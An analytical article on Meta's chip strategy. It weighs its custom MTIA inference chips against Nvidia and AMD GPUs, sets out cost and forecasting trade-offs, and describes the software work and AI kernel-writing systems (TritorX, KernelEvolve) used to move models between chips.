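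Reinforcement learning may be the easiest part of training to move to MTIA. A model generates tokens when it attempts a task, just as it does when it answers a user, so Meta could run the attempts on its inference chips and compute the weight updates on GPUs. Meta hasn't announced a plan to do this.

Chips other than GPUs can also train large models. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, but it has been building those chips for over a decade.

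AMD is closer than MTIA to being a second source for training. Zhang and colleagues report that Meta has optimised language-model training on clusters of more than 2,000 MI350X GPUs, although they leave a full analysis of its performance for later. They also describe language models as relatively uniform compared with recommendation models, which have many kinds of operation to tune. That should make the move to AMD easier, and Meta now uses AI agents to fix much of the code that breaks when engineers transfer it from Nvidia's software. But a cluster of 2,000 GPUs is much smaller than Prometheus. At the interruption rate Meta reports for Muse Wonder, it would run for about a day between faults, so success at that size is weak evidence about a job 50 times as large.

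### The training chip Meta dropped

Meta tried to design its own training chip, Olympus, which was also meant for inference. It was due in 2028 or 2029, according to 杨. In February 2026 The Information reported that Meta had abandoned it. Çıtak (2026), summarising the report on 27 February in *Meta scraps advanced AI training chip after design roadblocks*, wrote that Meta had given up its most advanced training chip and was moving to a simpler version. Li's remarks about future training chips came five days later, so Meta had not given up on designing one.

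Ma and colleagues write that Meta planned to build Olympus with processor cores from Rivos that work in a similar way to Nvidia's. A programmer writes instructions for a single thread, and the hardware runs many threads at once. MTIA's cores instead apply each instruction to a fixed group of numbers, and the programmer or compiler has to arrange the data to suit. The Rivos cores might have made it easier for researchers to move their training code to Olympus, had the chip's software been ready.

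Song's own explanation in September put more weight on cost. A simple example shows why buying GPUs for training makes a 30% premium for a dual-purpose chip hard to justify. Suppose Meta needs 100 chips, 80 for inference and 20 for training, and an inference chip costs one unit. A dual-purpose chip at 1.3 units would cost 130 in total. If Meta buys 80 inference chips and 20 GPUs instead, it spends less as long as each GPU costs under 2.5 units:

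(130 − 80) ÷ 20 = 2.5

The example assumes that a GPU and a dual-purpose chip train equally fast. If half the chips were for training, the GPUs would have to cost less than 1.6 units each, so the case for a dual-purpose chip is stronger for a company that does more training. A single design would also let Meta move chips between training and running models as demand changed, a benefit the calculation doesn't include.

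Some people inside Meta doubt that the successor project, Phoebe, will survive. Even if it does, the design won't go to the factory until 2028, so Meta will need to buy its large training chips for at least the next two years.

### What runs Muse

Lee and colleagues write that Meta trained the Muse models, including Muse Wonder, on the first phase of Prometheus, and that the site has two Nvidia platforms. One is Catalina, Meta's two-rack version of the GB200. The other is probably the GB300, since Nvidia reports that Meta trained Muse Spark Open on it. Systems based on Vera Rubin were due to arrive soon.

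Ma and colleagues criticised the Catalina design as a costly mistake for language models. According to Lee and colleagues, Catalina gave each GPU 800 gigabits per second of network capacity before the rest of the industry had it, an advantage the critics don't consider. The extra capacity is useful for training across many racks, but it doesn't address the complaint about unused CPUs and memory.

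It is harder to tell which chips serve Muse to users, but most of the evidence points to Nvidia. Meta prepared a version of Muse Spark Open in Nvidia's 4-bit format for Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Nvidia reports separate maximum speeds for it of 50,000 tokens per second per GPU and 600 per second for one user. (Generating 600 tokens a second one at a time would require reading parameters at 12.6 TB/s, which is faster than a single Blackwell GPU can read, so that speed needs several GPUs or a way to produce more than one token per step.) The model runs well on Nvidia's hardware, but any customer can run the published version this way, so the speeds aren't evidence of how Meta runs its own products. The October agreement under which Nvidia is helping to make Muse cheaper to run is stronger evidence that Meta serves it on Nvidia GPUs.

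Meta's AMD GPUs or the TPUs it gets from Google could also be serving Muse, but Meta hasn't published how it divides the work.

The evidence of generative models running on MTIA comes only from tests, not from serving the public. In March, Meta said it had put recommendation models into production on MTIA, but it described language models such as Llama only as "tested". In September, engineers ran Meta's own models on the first MTIA 450 samples.

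Muse's smaller models seem the best candidates to move to MTIA. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presented Muse Ember on 9 November as a model for work that agents repeat all day, such as calling tools, extracting information and reading long documents. Meta would run this work in large volumes, so a small saving per token would add up, and a small model needs fewer chips to exchange data with each other. Such a model could run first on MTIA 400, which Meta plans to deploy before MTIA 450.

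## Keeping options open as models change

Meta is designing its inference chips around a forecast of what its models will need in 2027. Song told CNBC that workloads change so fast that the company wants "options", and gave this as the reason for its large GPU deals. The argument has three premises:

1. Engineers settle a chip's design about two years before Meta can use it in large numbers.
2. Nobody can reliably forecast AI models that far ahead.
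3. When a forecast fails, a general-purpose chip loses less of its value than a custom one.

The two-year lag is Meta's own estimate. Nvidia and AMD also design their chips years ahead and can also guess wrong, but a GPU can switch to other work more easily, and Meta could resell one it no longer needed. Meta also has to fix an MTIA design before it knows what its models will look like, whereas it can often wait to order a GPU until its specifications are public. Zhang and colleagues give a similar reason for Meta's mixed fleet, saying it lets the company switch to whatever hardware is cheapest as the market changes.

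Meta gives up some of this freedom when it places a firm order. In its AMD deal, only the five gigawatts it isn't obliged to buy work like a financial option.

### When a cheaper chip is worth the risk

An example with invented numbers shows how the risk of a bad forecast compares with the saving from a custom chip. Suppose a block of computing costs $100 million on GPUs and $60 million on custom chips. If the forecast fails, the custom chips are useless and Meta has to buy the GPUs as well. With a probability *p* of failure, the expected cost of building, in millions of dollars, is:

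60 + 100*p*

If the custom chip saves 40%, building it is cheaper for Meta on average as long as the chance of failure is below 40%. If it saved only 20%, the chance of failure would have to be below 20%.

Meta can make different choices for different parts of its work. Suppose it needs ten of these blocks, six to run established kinds of model and four to run newer kinds. The forecast has a 5% chance of failing for the six and a 50% chance for the four.

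| Choice | Six predictable blocks | Four unpredictable blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs for everything | $600 million | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Custom chips for everything | $390 million | $440 million | $830 million |
| Custom chips for the predictable work, GPUs for the rest | $390 million | $400 million | $790 million |

The mixture is cheapest. The example overstates how much value custom chips lose when models change, since they rarely become useless, and understates how much GPUs lose. It also assumes that Meta can tell which of its work is predictable.

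### What happened to MTIA 200

MTIA 200 is a good test of the argument. It was in production by April 2024, so if the usual two-year lag applied, engineers settled its design around spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November. Meta's *Introducing Our Next Generation Infrastructure for AI* (2024) presented it as a chip for ranking and recommending ads, but also listed generative AI products among the things Meta's infrastructure now had to support. MTIA 200 was poorly suited to those products.

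One of the failed assumptions, that inference needs only one chip, had been reasonable at the time. According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), data-centre inference usually ran on a single chip before language models, and only training needed a supercomputer. Large language models need several chips for inference because their parameters don't fit on one. MTIA 200 has no fast links to other chips, so Meta couldn't solve this by adding more chips.

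The forecast for recommendation was much more accurate. Meta still had an enormous amount of recommendation work, and MTIA 200 did it at an average cost 44% lower than GPUs. Language models added to Meta's computing needs without replacing the old ones, so the chips stayed useful and Meta bought GPUs for the new work. This supports Song's case for having GPUs, but it also suggests that a custom chip can remain useful despite a badly wrong forecast if its original job continues.

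Meta's earlier inference chips did worse. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that Meta once relied heavily on Intel's NNP-I inference accelerator, but GPUs soon replaced it. According to Joshi, the first MTIA chip had also become less viable by the time Meta decided against using it widely. Both chips were for recommendation, so a custom chip can fall behind even when the kind of work stays the same, because the models keep growing.

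### A new chip every six months

Meta also responds to uncertain forecasts by designing chips more often. In the March roadmap, Song and his co-authors write that Meta can now ship a new chip roughly every six months. They say this lets Meta adapt each chip to new model designs, number formats and ways of serving models, and adopt new manufacturing processes, memory and packaging sooner. Chiplets and shared racks make this pace possible.

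Frequent releases don't necessarily shorten the two-year lag. They mainly shorten the wait for the next design to begin. If a new kind of model appears at a random moment, this is how long it takes to influence a chip in production:

| Time from design to use | Time between designs | Shortest wait | Longest wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 4 years | 3 years |
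| 2 years | 6 months | 2 years | 2.5 years | 2.25 years |
| 1 year | 6 months | 1 year | 1.5 years | 1.25 years |

Moving from a design every two years to one every six months shortens the average wait for the next design by nine months. Reusing chiplets would save more time if it also cut the time from design to use. Meta says it can make some improvements in months rather than years, but it hasn't published the design time for any of its 2026 chips.

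Constellation Research considered this approach more important than the chips themselves, because it keeps Meta from getting "boxed in". The pace is unusually fast, though. *KernelEvolve* (2026), a paper by Meta engineers on automated kernel writing, puts the usual gap between hardware generations at 12 to 18 months. Meta also has little record of working faster. MTIA 200 was in production by April 2024, and the first public sign of MTIA 300 in production came almost two years later.

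Each generation also needs testing and new software. Meta warns in a post about KernelEvolve that a kernel tuned for one MTIA generation will underperform on the next. If Meta released a chip every six months and kept each one for five years, it would have ten generations in service at once. Some could share kernels, but engineers would still have to check that every important model ran correctly and quickly on each generation it used.

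Meta also has to recover the cost of its older chips as newer ones arrive. Once it has paid for a chip, it makes sense to keep using it as long as its work is worth more than its power and upkeep cost. But in a data centre that can't get more electricity, the old chip takes power that a new one could use better. Meta might then retire MTIA 300 early to make room for MTIA 500, leaving fewer years of savings to cover the cost of designing the older chip.

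Meta can also build some flexibility into a chip, as it did with MTIA 300's adjustable network connections, but it can't change a chip's memory bandwidth or arithmetic speed afterwards.

### From PyTorch to a chip

An option to use another chip is worth little if Meta's models can't run on it. Meta writes its models in PyTorch, which describes a model as a series of operators, such as matrix multiplication or sorting. PyTorch's full operator library, called ATen, has more than 540 of them, and a chip needs a kernel for every operator it runs. A model gets from PyTorch to the chip like this:

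1. PyTorch either runs the operators one at a time or captures the whole model as a graph of connected operators.
2. If it has a graph, a compiler called TorchInductor combines neighbouring operators where possible, so that the chip doesn't have to write every intermediate result to memory and read it back.
3. TorchInductor writes kernels for the combined operators in Triton, a Python-like language for programming accelerators. Engineers write other Triton kernels by hand.
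4. A Triton compiler translates each kernel into instructions for an Nvidia GPU, an AMD GPU or an MTIA chip.
5. The chip's runtime software manages its memory and decides when each kernel runs.

In principle, only the last two steps depend on the chip. Meta says that it runs production models on GPUs and MTIA at the same time, and that models need no MTIA-specific rewrites. That is plausible for the PyTorch code that model developers write, but some of the kernels underneath do need rewriting. For language models, Meta has added a plug-in to vLLM that replaces important operators, such as attention, with MTIA versions.

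MTIA works quite differently from a GPU. *Triton for MTIA* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes building a Triton compiler for MTIA 200. On a GPU, the hardware switches to another group of threads when one has to wait, and caches automatically keep recently used data nearby. On MTIA 200, small processor cores send commands to fixed-function units that work on whole blocks of data. The software has to move data into local memory itself and arrange the commands so that the next block arrives while the chip processes the current one.

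Triton's existing compiler did not account for this, so Meta's engineers wrote a new one. It tries to assign each operation to a fixed-function unit and uses the slower programmable cores for the rest. It also looks for regular patterns of memory access, because the chip's fast data-transfer engine can handle only those.

Zhu and colleagues tested the result by moving 16 Triton kernels from GPUs to MTIA 200. Eleven worked directly and were fast enough. The other five needed changes:

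- Two calculated memory addresses in a way that the fast transfer engine couldn't use.
- One gave a slightly different numerical answer because MTIA handles mixed number formats differently.
- The remaining two were so complex that engineers had to optimise them specifically for MTIA.

The changes to the first three were minor. The team also found GPU kernels that relied on some GPU compilers filling the unused part of a block of data with zeros, although Triton doesn't define what goes there. MTIA left the old contents in place, which caused wrong answers. Correcting the kernels fixed the problem on MTIA without breaking them on GPUs.

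Kernels written in Triton were also fast. They reached over 80% of the chip's theoretical limit on matrix multiplication, about the same as C++ kernels hand-tuned by experts. In one recommendation model, kernels that TorchInductor generated were 31% faster in total than the handwritten ones they replaced. The whole model sped up by only 4% because those kernels accounted for a small part of its running time.

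By the second quarter of 2025, Meta was using Triton on MTIA 200 for about 60 types of model, triple the number in the previous quarter. In those models, Triton kernels covered half the layers and 47% of the running time outside matrix multiplication. Meta had earlier created its own language for MTIA, KNYFE, which matched the speed of expert C++ code, but only the most experienced engineers could use it comfortably, so Meta abandoned it for Triton. This was sensible for a company that wants options, because a kernel that runs at nearly full speed on three kinds of chip is often more useful than one that runs at full speed on only one.

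### When one operator is missing

A missing kernel is worse than a slow one because it can prevent a model from running on the chip. Meta's advertising models use more than 200 operators to prepare their inputs, for example to turn a continuous value such as age into a numbered category. If MTIA lacks a kernel for one of these operators, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate CPU servers.

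*KernelEvolve* reports that for one production model on MTIA, 99% of requests finished within 61 milliseconds when the machine that sent the request also prepared the data. Preparing the data on separate CPU servers raised that time to 97 milliseconds, close to the 100-millisecond limit for advertising. The extra trip over the network alone added about 10 to 20 milliseconds.

The unsupported operators are often ordinary ones. Two data-preparation steps needed six operators that MTIA 200 didn't support, including ones for sorting and for finding unique values. Four of the six were still missing on the next generation, which the paper calls MTIA v3 (presumably MTIA 300).

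KernelEvolve estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise a kernel by hand for one platform. At that rate, 200 data-preparation operators would take 400 to 1,600 weeks of work for each new chip. With a new chip every six months, that would occupy between 15 and 62 engineers full-time. Many kernels can carry over from one generation to the next, so the real number is probably lower, but data preparation is only part of the work.

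### Kernels written by AI

Meta has built two AI systems to reduce this work. TritorX is designed to produce correct kernels for as many operators as possible, even if the kernels are slow. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A language model receives PyTorch's description of an operator and three worked examples, and writes a Triton kernel. A program checks that the code doesn't just call an existing PyTorch function. The system then compiles the kernel, runs it on a real MTIA chip and compares the results with those from a CPU. If any step fails, the language model receives the error and revises the kernel, up to 15 times in each of three attempts.

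The team ran over 20,000 tests on 568 operators, and counted an operator as covered only if its kernel passed all its tests. TritorX covered 481, or 84.7%. That total combines many runs, and the best single run in the main comparison reached 72%. The team also left out 61 operators, including those that use complex or random numbers. With these included, coverage would be 76%. Even so, TritorX produced many kernels with little human effort. On 200 MTIA chips, 95% of a run finished within two hours.

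TritorX did less well on real models. It produced working kernels for 80% to 87% of the operators in four models, so none of the four could run entirely on its kernels. The team also took kernels that had passed all the standard tests and ran them on inputs recorded from those models, and 16% to 20% failed. After TritorX revised the kernels using those failures, the share fell to between zero and 13%. Passing a large set of general tests is therefore weak evidence that a kernel is ready for production.

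TritorX can also write kernels before a chip exists. In one run on a simulator of a future MTIA generation, it covered 73.1% of the operators. From the failures, the chip and compiler engineers learned which features were missing while they could still change the design. This could help Meta keep to a six-month schedule, because software work wouldn't have to wait for the chips to be manufactured.

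KernelEvolve, the other system, searches for fast kernels by generating many versions, measuring each one, identifying what slows it down and developing the most promising versions further. No public language model has learned to program MTIA because the chip is proprietary, so KernelEvolve looks up the relevant parts of Meta's hardware manuals as it works. It produced correct kernels for all 160 fairly simple operators tested on each of three chips: an Nvidia H100, an AMD MI350 and MTIA v3. It also solved all 250 problems in KernelBench, a public test of AI kernel writing.

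The KernelEvolve paper compares five chips on a convolution, an operation that detects patterns along a sequence, such as a user's recent activity. The table shows how fast KernelEvolve's kernel runs relative to PyTorch's standard version and to a faster workaround that engineers commonly use.

| Chip | Compared with the standard version | Compared with the workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 1.77 times | 1.35 times |
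| Nvidia H100 | 2.30 times | 1.62 times |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75 times | 1.25 times |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54 times | 1.06 times |
| MTIA v3 | 6.54 times | 4.71 times |

MTIA gained most, probably because its existing software was the least developed. Similarly, KernelEvolve made one data-preparation step up to 9.3 times as fast on MTIA 200, where PyTorch lacked some of the operators, but at most 3.1 times as fast on MTIA v3, which supported more of them. The largest gain for any reported kernel, 17 times on MTIA, also partly reflects how slow the old code was.

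These kernels are also specialised for particular input sizes. The H100 version of the convolution ran at about half the speed of the workaround on inputs much larger than those it was tuned for. Meta therefore keeps the standard versions and switches back to them when they are faster. If a model changes shape, KernelEvolve may have to search again.

Whole models gained less than individual kernels, but the gains were still useful. Meta reports that KernelEvolve raised training speed by over 25% for an advertising model on MTIA, and inference speed by over 60% for Andromeda on Nvidia GPUs. Because the models and types of work differ, these figures don't show that Nvidia gains more. But automated kernel writing speeds up models on GPUs as well as on MTIA, so it doesn't necessarily make Meta's own chips more competitive.

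### Moving from Nvidia to AMD

AMD's GPUs are much more like Nvidia's than MTIA is, but moving to them still takes work. Much of Meta's older code is in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. AMD provides tools that translate it into HIP, its own equivalent, either during compilation or by rewriting the source code beforehand. Meta also uses AI agents to compile the translated code, read the error messages and make corrections until it works. If AMD has no version of a specialised Nvidia library, the agents can write a substitute.

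Zhang and colleagues found that most CUDA programs run on AMD GPUs after translation, but some run slowly. One reason is that Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's use groups of 64. Code written for groups of 32 can leave half of an AMD group idle.

Atomic operations cause a bigger problem. These let many threads update the same number without overwriting one another's changes, for example to count errors. The MI350X has eight compute chiplets, which have to coordinate every such update. When many threads update the same number at once, the MI350X can be more than ten times slower than Nvidia's B200.

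Translation can't fix this because the program itself has to work differently. In a kernel that checks for invalid table indices, Meta's engineers had each group of about a thousand threads add up its own errors and then update the shared total once. This cut atomic operations from about a million to a thousand. With 10% of the indices invalid, the kernel's running time fell from 9.0 milliseconds to 2.1.

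An AI agent later used the same idea on an attention kernel that had been taking twice as long on the MI350X as on the B200. It cut the kernel's time from 32 milliseconds to 14, making it 15% to 20% faster than the B200's and speeding up training of the whole model by 25%. The agents succeeded on more than 80% of the dozens of Triton kernels that Meta gave them. The idea also made similar kernels about ten times as fast on MTIA, so some of the work on one alternative to Nvidia helps with another.

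AMD's MI350X roughly matches Nvidia's B200 on Meta's recommendation models, after changes that made training up to 1.5 times as fast as with the translated code alone. A buyer who tested only the translated code could have rejected the GPU. About two years after Meta began using AMD GPUs for inference in 2024, they could run over 60% of its production model types by resource use, which gives Meta an alternative to Nvidia for much of its work.

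### What the options cost

The salaries are a small part of the cost for a company of Meta's size. If 1,000 engineers worked on moving and tuning models, at an assumed $1 million each per year, they would cost $1 billion a year, or less than 1% of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026. A mixed fleet would roughly cover that if it made Meta's new hardware even 1% cheaper for the same work. A smaller company with the same software problem would find that expense much harder to justify.

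Slow tuning can waste much of a new chip's early capacity. Engineers spent eight months tuning one important advertising model for MTIA 200. If a whole generation of chips ran at half speed for the first eight months of a five-year life and at full speed after that, Meta would lose about 7% of the computing work it had paid for. If tuning took one month, the loss would be under 1%. Meta says KernelEvolve does in hours what used to take experts weeks, so faster tuning may be its most valuable effect.

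Engineers could run whole models on the first MTIA 450 samples immediately, which is some evidence that Meta's software is now ready earlier. But Meta hasn't said how many of the kernels AI wrote.

AI-written kernels seem to be making it cheaper for Meta to keep its chip options open. Nearly all the evidence comes from the teams that built the tools, but they report failures and slowdowns as well as successes, which makes the results more believable. The savings also apply to AMD GPUs, so they strengthen Meta's bargaining position with Nvidia whether or not MTIA succeeds.

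Some problems remain. Hammond and colleagues expect AI to produce more kernels than people can review, so Meta will have to rely on automated tests that sometimes miss errors. When Meta added AMD GPUs to the training fleet, engineers also had to find and fix new kinds of hardware fault, including ones that silently corrupt results, and a kernel generator can't do that work.

Better software can't make up for hardware that a chip doesn't have. A faster kernel can help a model use all of MTIA 200's memory bandwidth, but it can't add bandwidth. Meta can therefore move a model only between chips whose hardware can run it, and it still needs to buy GPUs to train its largest generative models.
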